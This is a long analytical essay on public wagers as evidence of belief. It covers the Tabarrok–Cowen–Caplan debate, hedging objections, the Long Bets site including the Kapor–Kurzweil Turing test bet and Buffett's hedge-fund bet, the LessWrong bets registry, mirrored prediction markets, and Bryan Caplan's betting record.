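The design removes Silver's financial interest in the outcome, but it does much less for accuracy than Tabarrok claimed. Suppose the two sides of the bet add up to $10,000, Silver publishes a probability *q* for Obama, and the true probability is *p*. A bet on Obama risks *q* × $10,000 of his salary to win the rest, so on average he gains (*p* − *q*) × $10,000. A bet on Romney loses him the same amount on average. The coin makes the two bets equally likely, so his average gain is zero whatever number he publishes. If the true chance is 80% and he carelessly publishes 60%, he is equally likely to get the bet that gains $2,000 on average and the one that loses $2,000 on average.

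Silver's accuracy affects only the size of the swings. His typical gain or loss (the standard deviation) is $4,000 with an accurate forecast of 80% and about $4,470 with a careless 60%. The swings are smallest when *q* equals *p*, which gives a forecaster who dislikes risk a weak reason to be accurate. De Finetti's version of the experiment gives a stronger reason, because the opponent chooses the side after seeing the number. If the *Times* had let Silver's critics choose and kept their choice secret until after the election, a well-informed critic would have taken Obama's side against a forecast of 60%, and Silver would have lost $2,000 on average.

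Silver's career was also at stake, a larger interest that no blind bet could remove. When WNYC's presenter asked whether he would ever work again if Romney won, he laughed and said he wouldn't if some people in the media establishment got their way.

Tabarrok's slogan comes from a different argument in the same post, that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs someone who knows the subject, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Suppose two pundits each claim to be 90% sure of something and can risk $80 to win $20. The first has good grounds and is right 90% of the time, so she gains $10 per bet on average. The second is guessing and is right half the time, so he loses $30 per bet on average. That $30 is the tax, and it goes to whoever bets against him. But the signal depends on the pundits being free to refuse, and Silver would not have been under the blind bet. The tax also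 falls as heavily on sincere mistakes, such as Ehrlich's losing bet on metals, as on empty talk.

### A tax on ideas

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, had used the same metaphor against betting three years earlier. In March 2009 Greg Mankiw, a Harvard economist who had advised George W. Bush, doubted the Obama administration's growth forecast, and Paul Krugman accused him of being deliberately obtuse. Mankiw asked Krugman to bet that real GDP in 2013 would be at least 15.6% above its 2008 level, as the administration's figures implied. Krugman did not take the bet.

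In *Must you bet your views?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), Cowen objected to a general duty to bet on one's views, which he feared would become "a tax upon ideas". He argued that a prolific blogger gives opinions on hundreds of policy questions, and hundreds of people might want to bet with him, so he should be free to turn them all down.

On Econlib (2009), Caplan described how his answer developed. He first thought it would tax false ideas, then conceded it would also tax thinking out loud. He finally decided it would tax people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. This last answer is close to the betting norm, and it answers Cowen's worry about hundreds of topics, since somebody who is only trying out an idea can say so. It doesn't fully answer his worry about hundreds of challengers, because someone who stands by a claim can't accept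 every bet. But one or two bets at fair odds would be enough to test him, and he could point later challengers to those.

Krugman's case shows why the odds and the threshold must also fit the claim. The economist Barkley Rosser argued in the comments that Krugman thought Obama's stimulus plan too small, so he had no reason to expect the economy to hit the administration's target. Another reader replied that Krugman could have proposed a lower figure, say 8%. Real GDP in 2013 was only about 6% above its 2008 level, so Mankiw would have won either bet. Still, Krugman's refusal is weak evidence of whether he believed his argument, because Mankiw took his number from the administration.

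In *Cheap Talk* (2009), the political scientist Henry Farrell wanted people who had advocated major wars, and been wrong for reasons obvious at the time, to be held accountable. But he also valued commentators as a source of new ways of thinking, which can be useful without being right. The betting norm is much better suited to holding commentators accountable than to encouraging new ideas.

### Hedging

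Noah Smith, an economist and blogger who agreed with Caplan that people are too certain about the economy, raised a more technical objection. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), he argued that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. For example, the economist Brad DeLong had given him 50:1 odds that US inflation would not go over 5% by July 2015. By accepting, Smith seemed to show that he thought the chance of inflation going over 5% was at least 2%. But he had also bet the other way with Patrick Chovanec, giving him 25:1 odds. If inflation went over 5%, Smith would win 50 units from DeLong and pay 25 to Chovanec. If it stayed below, he would lose one unit and win one. He could not lose overall, so no one could infer from the two bets what he expected inflation to do.

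Smith's hedge may have been less perfect than he said. According to the terms in Bet On It's *Keynesian Bets*, DeLong had to pay only if unemployment also averaged at least 6% over the same year. If the bet with Chovanec lacked this condition, high inflation with low unemployment would have left Smith owing 25 pizza dinners and collecting none.

Smith's two bets cancelled out, but a single bet can mislead too. Suppose Carla owns bonds that will lose $10,000 in value if inflation goes over 5%, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of that. Someone offers her a bet that wins her $8,500 if inflation goes over 5% and loses her $1,500 if it doesn't. She would need a 15% chance of winning to break even, so on its own the bet loses her $500 on average (0.1 × 8,500 − 0.9 × 1,500).

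| | Inflation over 5% | Inflation under 5% | Average at Carla's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds alone | −$10,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Bet alone | +$8,500 | −$1,500 | −$500 |
| Bonds and bet | −$1,500 | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |

With the bet, Carla loses $1,500 whatever happens. She may well accept it, for the same reason people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. An observer who saw only the bet would wrongly conclude that she puts the chance of high inflation above 15%.

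Tabarrok conceded the point about Smith's bets in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) but thought the situation unusual. Hedging requires another asset that pays off on the same event, and for most claims no such asset exists. He had once bet Caplan about how an expert would answer a question, and nobody could offset that risk in a market. The size of the bet also matters. If Carla had risked $15 to win $85, the winnings would have covered less than 1% of her possible loss on the bonds, so she would have had almost no reason to treat the bet as insurance. The hedging objection is therefore stronger for large bets on things like inflation, where people already have a lot at stake, than for small bets on unusual questions.

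Smith also raised a different weakness of small bets, that people make them for fun, for attention or out of pride. He said he had bet with DeLong largely to publicise how low inflation was and as an excuse to go out for pizza. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, adds that the public hears about only some bets, and that the other party may know something the bettor doesn't.

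### Portfolios as the real bets

If a single bet can't be interpreted without knowing the rest of a person's holdings, the holdings as a whole may be better evidence of what that person believes. Cowen argued in 2009 that investment portfolios are people's "real bets", and in 2013 he tweeted that portfolios reveal beliefs while bets reveal personality traits and public posturing.

Caplan tested the 2009 version by publishing his own finances. He wrote on Econlib (2009) that he had saved about 30% of his after-tax income throughout his working life, was paying off a 30-year mortgage as slowly as possible, and kept all his liquid savings in internationally diversified share funds. When he asked readers what he was betting on, they named high inflation, the long-run health of the world economy, the difficulty of beating the market, and the absence of a global catastrophe. (People later made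 the same kind of inference about those who expect human extinction, asking why they don't borrow heavily.) One reader listed three explanations for the international funds alone, and another thought his saving rate mostly reflected a high income. Most of these readings are plausible, which supports Caplan's view that a portfolio is consistent with a wide range of beliefs.

In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, published on Bet On It, Caplan added that portfolios rarely change. He wrote that Cowen changed his mind a hundred times a day but had followed the same simple investment strategy for years. Caplan thought that ordinary people keep their beliefs separate from their finances. They may think a little about inflation when choosing a pension fund, but they think about almost nothing else when betting on it. He concluded that the best way to find out what people think about a question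 is to press them to bet on it.

Cowen replied in July 2013, also on Marginal Revolution, that Caplan was undercutting his own work. Caplan's theory of rational irrationality holds that people think more carefully when they have more to lose from being wrong. On that theory, decisions about large sums should reveal more than a $100 bet. Cowen also argued that if people hardly ever adjust their portfolios, they must be nearly indifferent across a wide range of them. A small bet falls within that range, so people can make one to express themselves, much as a fan cheers for a basketball player. He suggested judging what people really think by whom they married, how much they spend and how they use their time.

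Like Ramsey, Cowen judges belief by action, and Smith took up the underlying puzzle a few days later in Noahpinion's *What does it even mean to "believe" something?* (2013). But the large actions Cowen has in mind depend on hundreds of beliefs at once. Someone's marriage reveals a lot about them, though not what they expect inflation to be in 2015. Cowen is right that a small bet is weak evidence of deep conviction. The portfolio is worse evidence about any particular claim, however, because nobody can work out which belief it expresses, while a small bet concerns a single question.

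Caplan later described another of Cowen's arguments as the nuclear option. If bettors have such foresight, Cowen asked, why don't they own successful hedge funds? On Econlib, where he reported this, Caplan also stated his own view more modestly, saying that a single bet proves little but a long record of winning is a strong sign of good judgement. His 2009 reply applies here too. A portfolio of shares bundles a narrow set of questions, and many claims that people argue about have no traded asset tied to them.

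### Refusals

People in the dispute disagreed more about what it means to refuse a bet than about what it means to accept one. Hardly anybody claimed that accepting a bet proves a belief. Caplan wrote in Bet On It that a normal person who won't put money on a claim is "being shifty as a weasel", and in the later Econlib post that refusing to bet at all shows that deep down you know you don't know what you are talking about. An EconLog blogger objected that fear of losing money is not the only human motive. He compared such challenges to boys daring another boy to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he won't.

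In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado, an economist who knew the George Mason group, took a position between the two camps. He accepted Smith's point about hedging and added a reason for sincere people to avoid betting. People's careers and reputations depend on being right, so betting on their own opinions adds to a risk that is already too large. But someone who really believes a claim should also expect to win, and that expected gain should often outweigh the extra risk, so a refusal is still informative. He also thought that a bet creates a new asset that other assets can't easily reproduce, so it adds to what a portfolio can show.

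Refusing a bet seems to count against a claim, but how much depends on the terms. Scarborough's refusal of even money meant very little. If he had also turned down better odds of 2:1 and then 3:1, his claim that the race was a toss-up would have been hard to take seriously.

Dourado worried that the norm might frighten people into repeating conventional views to avoid being asked to bet. Some unfounded claims turn out to be true, and a society that hears fewer of them might find the truth more slowly. This is a stronger form of Cowen's argument about a tax on ideas. Long odds, like Wegener's 1:4, are a partial remedy, but they help only if other people respect a claim made with 20% confidence, and crowds that demand bets often don't. A Discover blogger who took up Tabarrok's slogan during the 2012 campaign admitted that he had come close to harassing sceptical commenters to make them bet.

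On Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked in response why society lets academics and bloggers gain status by speculating about important things at all, if encouraging accuracy were harmful. His question has some force against Cowen, who gains status that way, but less against Dourado, who worried only about how many unconventional claims people would make.

The slogan holds up best against these objections as a claim about clarity. Tabarrok wrote in 2013 that a tax on bullshit reduces its supply, because people who expect a challenge think harder and speak more precisely. He quoted Adam Ozimek, another economics blogger, who complained that writers often convey an attitude towards a position without making a specific criticism of it. Agreeing on the terms of a bet forces them to say what they mean. This benefit doesn't depend on what else the bettors own or why they are betting, and they can get most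 of it even if they fail to agree on terms. Tabarrok said there was empirical evidence that small bets change what people say, but his only example was that prediction markets with small stakes work well, which is evidence of accuracy more than clarity.

Art Carden, an economist who sided with Caplan, describes a Twitter exchange in which someone asked why supporters of betting don't bet more (Carden 2013). Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet is like pulling teeth. Carden then asked whether anyone would bet on whether a betting norm would exist in ten years. He wanted the "yes" side, at favourable odds. But he first had to say what a betting norm among pundits and scholars would look like, and he did not have an answer.

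## Long Bets and the LessWrong registry: recording and enforcing public wagers

Even with a definition, Carden's ten-year bet on the betting norm would have needed someone to keep the terms, hold the money and announce the result. The website Long Bets does all three. The Long Now Foundation of San Francisco runs it to encourage long-term thinking. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002, and Kelly calls it an accountability mechanism in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. According to Wired's *Wanna Bet?* (2002), which published the first predictions, people rarely go back to old claims about the future and tend to remember only the few that came true.

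### From prediction to payout

Under Long Bets' published rules, a bet starts as a prediction. Anyone can submit one under their real name for a $50 fee, with an argument for why the subject matters and why they will be right. The subject must be important to society or science, and the end date must be at least two years away. Someone who disagrees can then challenge the prediction with an argument of their own. It becomes a bet only when the predictor accepts the challenger and they agree on stakes of at least $200 each. The minimum was $1,000 at launch (Finney, 2002, *Long Bets Foundation*). The odds are always even.

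Both bettors pay their stakes at the start. The foundation holds the money in a form of escrow, but the stakes are legally donations to it, and neither bettor gets anything back. Each names a charity, and the winner's charity receives the pot. This arrangement keeps the site clear of American gambling law. Until the bet is settled, the money is invested in a pool called the Farsight Fund. The foundation takes half of the growth to pay for the service and leaves the rest in the pot.

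If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. It warns that it cannot legally guarantee that the money will reach the chosen charity, although a public failure to pay would badly damage the foundation.

Simon had to trust Ehrlich to post a cheque, and Long Bets removes that risk. But its even-odds rule excludes many sincere disagreements. Anna, who thought an event 30% likely, and Ben, who thought it 5% likely, would both want to bet against it at even odds. Wegener could not have offered his 1:4 odds there. The foundation argues that a plain win or loss forces bettors to write clear terms. That is a good reason to rule out partial wins, but a bet at 4:1 also ends in a plain win or loss.

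### Kapor against Kurzweil

The first bet on Long Bets, *Bet 1* (2002), concerns artificial intelligence. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil challenged him. The combined stakes of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

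In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and with people, and the computer succeeds if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judge should be. Kurzweil (2002) set out rules he had prepared in consultation with Kapor in *A wager on the Turing test*.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, take two of the seats and choose the third member together. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. In each trial, every judge chats for two hours with each of the four candidates (the three foils and the computer), for a total of 24 hours. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human)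 to 4 (most human).

At least two judges must take the computer for a human, and its median rank must be at least as high as those of at least two of the three foils. If the judges rank it 2, 3 and 4, for example, its median is 3, so at least two foils must have medians of 3 or less.

A session has at least three trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. Suppose a computer imitates people perfectly, so that the judges can only guess, and each judge labels as a machine only the candidate he ranks lowest. Such a computer meets both conditions in 56% of trials (9 in 16). Its chance of passing the session is 92% if it must succeed in one of three trials, 59% if two, and 18% if all three. The committee would have to choose the number, and each bettor or his stand-in has a vote.

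The best-known claim that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Participants chatted with a person and a computer system at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was human. They chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. But the judges in the bet would have two hours with each candidate.

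*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, using the older GPT-4, and only one participant mistook it for a human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so the researchers suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. This supports the bet's use of two-hour interviews, though it is weak evidence about newer models. The argument was still going on in January 2026, when Rapaport tried to sort out the positions in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026). By then few researchers used the test as a formal benchmark, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge.

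As of October 2026 the bet appears to be still open, with no public concession from either man and no announced session under their rules. Anyone on the committee who wants a session before the final one in 2029 has to pay for it. Kurzweil turned down a chance to claim victory in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

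One obstacle is that the computer has to lie for hours, and AI companies train their models to be honest. A commenter in Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will ever train an AI to deceive as thoroughly as the test demands, so by the letter of the rules Kurzweil should lose. Jones and Bergen needed only a prompt to make GPT-4.5 pose as a person, which weakens this objection. The same commenter thought Kapor might concede without a test if he came to believe that machines could pass.

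Kapor's and Kurzweil's written arguments have both held up poorly. Kapor thought a machine that learned from books would fail because people cannot put most of what they know about human experience into words. Kurzweil expected success to come from reverse-engineering the brain. GPT-4.5 learned mainly from text, and OpenAI did not build it by copying a brain. Whoever wins may therefore have been right for the wrong reason, which readers can see only because Long Bets made both men write their reasons down.

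### Buffett against Protégé Partners

The largest bet on the site was about investment fees. Warren Buffett, head of Berkshire Hathaway, predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a portfolio of funds of hedge funds over the ten years from 1 January 2008, after all fees. A fund of funds spreads money over many hedge funds and charges its own fee on top of theirs. Ted Seides of Protégé Partners took the other side and chose five such funds, while Buffett chose a cheap Vanguard index fund.

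Fortune's *The Warren Buffett hedge fund bet tightens* (2011) reports that each side put up about $320,000. They bought a zero-coupon bond instead of using the Farsight Fund. Such a bond pays no interest but costs less than the sum it pays out at the end, which for this one was $1 million in December 2017. Interest rates then fell, and the bond's price rose much sooner than the two sides had expected. By November 2012 it had reached 95.7% of its final value, according to Investor Daily's *Buffett wins 10-year bet with hedge funds*. Holding it for five more years would have earned less than 1% a year. Fortune's *Buffett pulls ahead in wager against hedge funds* (2013) reports that both sides saw they could change the terms and probably raise more for the charity. They sold the bond and bought Berkshire shares.

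Protégé's funds led at first, during the financial crisis, but the index fund overtook them in the fifth year. The Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet* gives the final returns as 7.1% a year for the index fund and an average of 2.2% for Protégé's funds. At those rates, $100 would have grown to about $199 in the index fund and $124 in Protégé's funds.

Seides conceded in May 2017, more than seven months early. Morningstar's *Warren Buffett wins $1 million bet* quotes him as writing, "For all intents and purposes, the game is over. I lost." His concession did not speed up the payment, because a third party already held the stakes. The foundation ruled after the deadline, and Girls Inc. of Omaha, Buffett's chosen charity, received $2,222,279 in January 2018.

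Unlike Simon, Buffett was not lucky in his starting date, since his bet began just before a crash that favoured his opponent. Seides blamed an unexpectedly strong S&P 500, but its return of about 7% a year was close to its long-run average. The bet still covered only one ten-year period. But like Simmons's bet on oil, it tested the bettor's claim directly, and a gap of almost five percentage points a year is what one would expect if high fees were reducing returns.

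### What it costs to wait

In 2017, Gwern Branwen, a writer and experienced forecaster, wondered whether he could give more to charity by winning Long Bets. Some predictions on the site seemed nearly certain to fail, such as one from 2007 that Turkey would join the European Union by 2018. A donor who meant to give $1,000 could instead stake $500 against such a prediction and, by winning, send the same $1,000 to charity. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern found that the wait for bets to resolve usually makes this not worthwhile.

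He guessed that the Farsight Fund earned 3% a year for the pot, while a stock index would earn 7%. If a donor stakes $100 for *t* years and has a probability *p* of winning, her charity can expect *p* × $200 × 1.03^*t*. If she had invested the $100 in the index and donated it at the end, the charity would have received $100 × 1.07^*t*. Betting raises more only if *p* is greater than

½ × (1.07 / 1.03)^*t*.

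For a bet that ended at once, this would be the usual 50% for even odds. It rises with every year of waiting.

| Length of bet | Break-even probability if the fund earns 3% | If the fund earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 57% |
| 5 years | 60% | 70% |
| 10 years | 73% | 98% |
| 15 years | 89% | impossible |
| 18 years | 99% | impossible |
| 19 years or more | impossible | impossible |

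The Kapor–Kurzweil bet, made in 2002, runs for 27 years. On Gwern's assumptions, each $100 the winner staked will have become $444 for his charity. The same $100 would have become $621 in an index fund, so even someone certain of winning would have raised more by investing the money instead.

This conclusion depends on how the foundation takes its share. In *Long Term Bets*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) did a similar calculation for a 30-year bet and found that the foundation would keep 41% of the pot. He assumed an investment return of 4% a year above inflation, with the foundation taking half of the total growth at the end. Under this method the foundation can never take more than half of the pot, so a bettor who is sure to win always comes out ahead, and one who is about 85% sure breaks even. If the foundation instead takes half of the growth every year, the pot compounds at half the rate, and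 a 30-year bet loses money even for a certain winner. The published rules do not specify which method applies.

In the discussion of another of Kaufman's posts, *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the Long Bets programmer replied that the site exists to promote clarity and accountability. That is a fair answer to the criticism that it is a poor way to raise money, since Buffett could have donated without a bet.

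Gwern's evidence on accountability is harder to answer. In fifteen years Long Bets had recorded 29 bets, only about ten of them after 2005. Excluding Buffett's bet, the outstanding stakes came to $41,800. Of the predictions that had expired, more than three times as many were false as true, so the predictors, who should have been at least 50% confident, were badly overconfident. Hardly anyone had bet against them. In April and May 2017 Gwern offered to bet against four predictions, including one that it would be possible by 2020 to teleport objects such as textbooks, but only one predictor showed interest.

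They could ignore him because a predictor pays only the $50 fee and puts up no stake until he accepts a challenger. A commenter on Kaufman's post complained that Long Bets keeps displaying a prediction, without any note, after its author has declined a challenge. These refusals would be worth recording. Scarborough could reasonably refuse even money because he had called the election a toss-up, but somebody who has publicly predicted an event should think it more than 50% likely, and so should expect to win at even odds.

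Gwern suggested that the foundation wind Long Bets down by settling the bets with clear outcomes, sending the stakes in the others to the charities the bettors had named, and keeping the site as an archive. He argued that bets have to be made years before they can hold anyone to account, so even a burst of interest in 2017 would have achieved nothing for a long time, while the foundation kept paying for a service that almost nobody used. He also listed possible repairs: let bettors choose their odds, invest the money in a global stock index, reject predictions that nobody could judge, and perhaps make predictors pay their stakes in advance.

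Fixing the site seems better supported than closing it. His own calculation suggests that the odds rule and the low returns were driving serious bettors away, and the foundation could change both. Closing the site in 2017 would also have cancelled Kapor and Kurzweil's bet a few years before machines came close to passing the Turing test that would decide it.

### The LessWrong registry

LessWrong users keep a much simpler list, the *Bets Registry*, on a wiki page shared with the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for AI safety research. It arranges members' bets by the year in which they will be decided. The copy last edited on 21 May 2022 has six entries. The registry has no fee, minimum stake, time limit or restriction on odds. It also has no escrow or standing adjudicator, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations. Most entries link to the discussion in which the two people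 agreed on the bet.

Three of the six had passed their deadlines by 2022. The oldest was a $50 bet between Paul Crowley and a user called mattnewport on whether a politically motivated attack would kill ten or more people in the United States, or on a flight to or from it, during 2010. The entry does not show who took which side or who won.

In the second, Yudkowsky bet Rolf Andreassen $25 that the 2014 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics* would contain no five-sigma evidence of a Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought since the 1960s. Five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, means that chance alone would produce such a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. The evidence appeared, so Yudkowsky lost. LessWrong's revision history shows that an editor added the outcome to the entry but did not mention whether Yudkowsky paid.

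The third bet set $100 against $5 on whether *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, would win the Hugo award for best novel between 2013 and 2017. It did not. The bettors were Yudkowsky and Gwern, and the entry again does not state who took which side. The person backing the book must have risked the $5, since that required only a 4.8% chance of a Hugo (5/105) to break even, while risking the $100 would have required more than 95%. If the two sums follow the order of the names, Yudkowsky bet against his own book and Gwern lost $5, but that is a guess. The entry does not mention payment either.

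Robin Hanson's entry may never be settled. He and Joshua Fox bet $3,000, linked to the S&P 500, on whether the dominant kind of AI will be "ems", which are computer emulations of particular human brains, or systems that people design from scratch. The bet falls due when non-biological general intelligence has most of the world's computing power. Hanson has long argued that ems could well arrive first, so he presumably took that side. Linking the stake to a share index avoids a problem Gwern found in Long Bets, where a long wait shrinks the prize relative to other investments. AI developers have since put nearly all their effort into systems that do not copy a brain, which favours Fox. But the bet has no deadline, so Hanson need not concede before the condition is met.

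Yudkowsky is also a party to the other two bets, on superintelligence and on the state of the world in 2112. He is a party to four of the six, which suggests that editors mostly recorded the wagers of the site's best-known members. The list is incomplete even for him. In 2017 he bet Bryan Caplan about whether there will still be human beings on the Earth's surface in 2030, and nobody had added that bet five years later. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes that wager and a second one on the same terms with Greg Colbourn.

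Other bets are recorded on different sites. The *Betting* tag on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, collects posts announcing bets, including two by Vasco Grilo, one on human extinction and one on American unemployment. The tag page links to the posts but does not list their outcomes. The LessWrong registry is a poor guide to how often people in these circles bet, or how reliably they pay, because it omits many bets and its entries don't show whether the losers paid.

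### Markets that mirror a bet

Anyone can also open a public question about somebody else's wager. Many of these questions are on Metaculus, which collects probability forecasts with no money involved, or Manifold, where users trade in a play currency. Barnett (2020) set up the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on whether Kurzweil will win his bet with Kapor. In a copy from 2025, the probability was 85%, with 525 forecasters taking part. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in a copy from the same year.

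Kapor and Kurzweil's bet shows only which side of 50% each man was on in 2002. A mirrored question gives a probability from hundreds of people and records how it changes as new systems appear.

Long Bets collects arguments at the start of a wager, but comments on a prediction market can also show a bettor changing his mind later. In the comments on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, about a wager to which Barnett was a party, one of the two bettors wrote that they would very probably lose and that his AI timelines had been too long.

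A 25-point gap between two questions about the same bet would be hard to sustain in a large real-money market, because traders would buy the cheaper side until the prices met. On these sites nobody can earn cash by closing the gap, so it can last, and there is little reason to trust either figure to within ten points.

The two sites hosting mirrored questions don't hold Kapor's or Kurzweil's stake and can't make the loser pay. If a bet has no escrow, a mirrored question could resolve correctly and reward every accurate forecaster while the winner of the bet received nothing. The questions also depend on someone else's verdict. Manifold's pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. If Kapor conceded and the foundation accepted his concession, traders who had backed Kurzweil would collect even if no machine had completed the 24 hours of interviews.

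## Bryan Caplan's public betting record and the AI bet that went against him

Bryan Caplan has kept a fuller list of his own bets than the LessWrong registry, which omits many outcomes. In about 2010 Brian McDonald, a student at the University of Chicago, collected ten of them, including a couple Caplan had forgotten, and Caplan published them as *My Complete Bet Inventory*. Caplan (2020) later started a public spreadsheet, which he said he would update whenever he made or settled a bet. He had won 14 out of 14 by June 2017, 20 out of 20 by January 2020, and later 23 out of 23. Matthew Barnett, his opponent in the AI bet, put the count at 24 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

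Caplan usually bets $100 at even odds on economics or politics. In most cases, someone expected something dramatic and he bet against it.

| What Caplan bet on | His stake | Opponent's stake | His break-even probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Paul would not be the next US president (2007) | $200 | $1 | 99.5% | Won |
| No large country would leave the EU before 2020 (2008) | $100 | $100 | 50% | Won by a month |
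| US petrol would cost $3 or less in January 2018, in 2008 dollars (2008) | $100 | $100 | 50% | Won |
| US inflation would stay below 10% until 2016 (2009) | $100 | $100 | 50% | Won |
| European unemployment would exceed American by 1.5 points, 2009–2018 (2009) | $100 | $100 | 50% | Won |
| US unemployment would fall below 5% before September 2033 (2013) | $1 | $10 | 9% | Won in January 2016 |
| Global temperature would hardly rise, 2015–2029 (2014) | $333.33 | $1,000 | 25% | Open, almost certainly lost |

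Caplan made the betting norm into a personal vow, the Bettor's Oath, which Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) quotes at length. He promises that when someone challenges him, he will bet on his claim, refine it or retract it. He also promises to give a probability when asked and to state any reservations about a bet when he makes it. If he loses, he will pay promptly and not protest that he was "really right". If he wins, he will not shame the loser, who he says has more honour than people who never bet. He ends the oath by giving a 3% probability that something in it is wrong.

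Nobody holds the stakes in most of these bets, so they depend on both sides being honest. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, his opponent in a 2011 bet on education statistics describes working out that he had lost and admitting it to Caplan, who had misremembered the end date and thought the bet had another year to run.

### European and American unemployment

In 2009 unemployment in the United States rose above Europe's for the first time in decades, and defenders of Europe's stricter labour laws took this as support for those laws. Caplan expected Europe's rate to become the higher one again. He argued that because American employers can dismiss people easily, they cut jobs quickly in a slump and hire again soon afterwards. The writers he first challenged turned him down, but the Australian economist John Quiggin accepted. Caplan would win $100 if average unemployment over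 2009 to 2018 was at least 1.5 percentage points higher in the EU-15, the countries that belonged to the EU before 2004, than in the United States.

Caplan and Quiggin kept even odds and bargained over the threshold. Caplan proposed a gap of 1 point, Quiggin asked for 2.5, and they settled on 1.5. In *Bet with Bryan Caplan* (2009), Quiggin reasoned that if both had bargained sincerely, Caplan's best estimate of the gap lay between 1.5 and 2.5 points, and Quiggin's between 1 and 1.5. The bargaining therefore revealed more about their beliefs than the finished bet, which shows only which side of 1.5 each man was on. In *Quiggin Takes My Euro-Bet*, Caplan called the analysis fair and put his chance of winning at about 60%, so he expected to gain only $20.

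For two years Quiggin was ahead. In *Bet with Bryan Caplan, Year 2* (2010), he reported that the average gap so far was close to zero. But the gap then widened, and in *I Win My European Unemployment Bet*, Caplan (2019) reported final average unemployment rates of 6.8% for the United States and 10.3% for Europe.

Caplan wrote that the EU-15 average he and Quiggin had agreed on was no longer widely available, so he used one for nineteen countries, which he described as the EU-15 plus the Baltic states and Slovakia. His figure, 10.3%, looks too high for that group. An Econlib reader looked up the ten-year average for each EU-15 country, and the mean of these is 9.6% if every country counts equally and about the same if they are weighted by workforce. The 10.3% is probably the rate for the nineteen countries that then used the euro, a group that excludes Britain, Sweden and Denmark. On the agreed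 measure the gap was therefore about 2.8 points, not 3.5. Caplan still won easily, and Quiggin conceded by email without asking for the exact number.

Quiggin interpreted the bet differently because the United States imprisons a much larger share of its people. He estimated that counting the difference as unemployment would add about 1.3 points to the US rate. Caplan thought this made no sense, since most prisoners could find work if they were free. They agreed to settle the bet on the official rates, though they still disagreed about what the result would mean. Quiggin lost even with his adjustment, because the gap between the official rates was larger.

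Quiggin did not accept Caplan's explanation. In a reply that Caplan published as *Quiggin on Our European Unemployment Bet*, he blamed European austerity and Jean-Claude Trichet, who headed the European Central Bank until 2011. The bet can't separate these causes from labour law. The country averages ranged from 5.2% in Germany to 21% in Greece, and six of the fifteen countries did better than the United States. Caplan attributes Germany's figure to a loosening of its labour laws a few years earlier, and he calls the bet only a small extra piece of evidence for his theory. That seems right, because he forecast the gap between the two averages well, but this is little evidence of why they differ.

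### The European Union bet

Caplan's narrowest win came in a bet that had looked much safer. In *America Alone*, the Canadian commentator Mark Steyn cited an American intelligence forecast that the EU would collapse by 2020, and called it rather cautious. Caplan (2008) offered $100 at even odds that none of the thirteen members with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted within a day and suggested raising the stake to $1,000. In *Euro Bet II x3*, Caplan declined the increase because he thought his wife would be angry. David Henderson, who wrote for the same blog, took the bet on the same terms. He had made no extreme forecast, but thought Caplan's odds were too generous. A reader in England disagreed, putting the chance of a large country leaving at under 5% and probably under 1%.

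A week before Britain's referendum in June 2016, Caplan (2016) wrote that a vote to leave would not be enough for him to lose the bet. He would concede if the EU removed Britain from its list of members or if the British government officially announced a unilateral withdrawal, and he offered to accept an arbiter if his opponents objected. After Britain voted to leave, Steyn seemed to claim victory. Caplan responded, "I now think he will win", but said the terms were not yet satisfied. Some readers accused Caplan of wriggling, but Henderson, who stood to win $100, agreed that Caplan had not lost yet.

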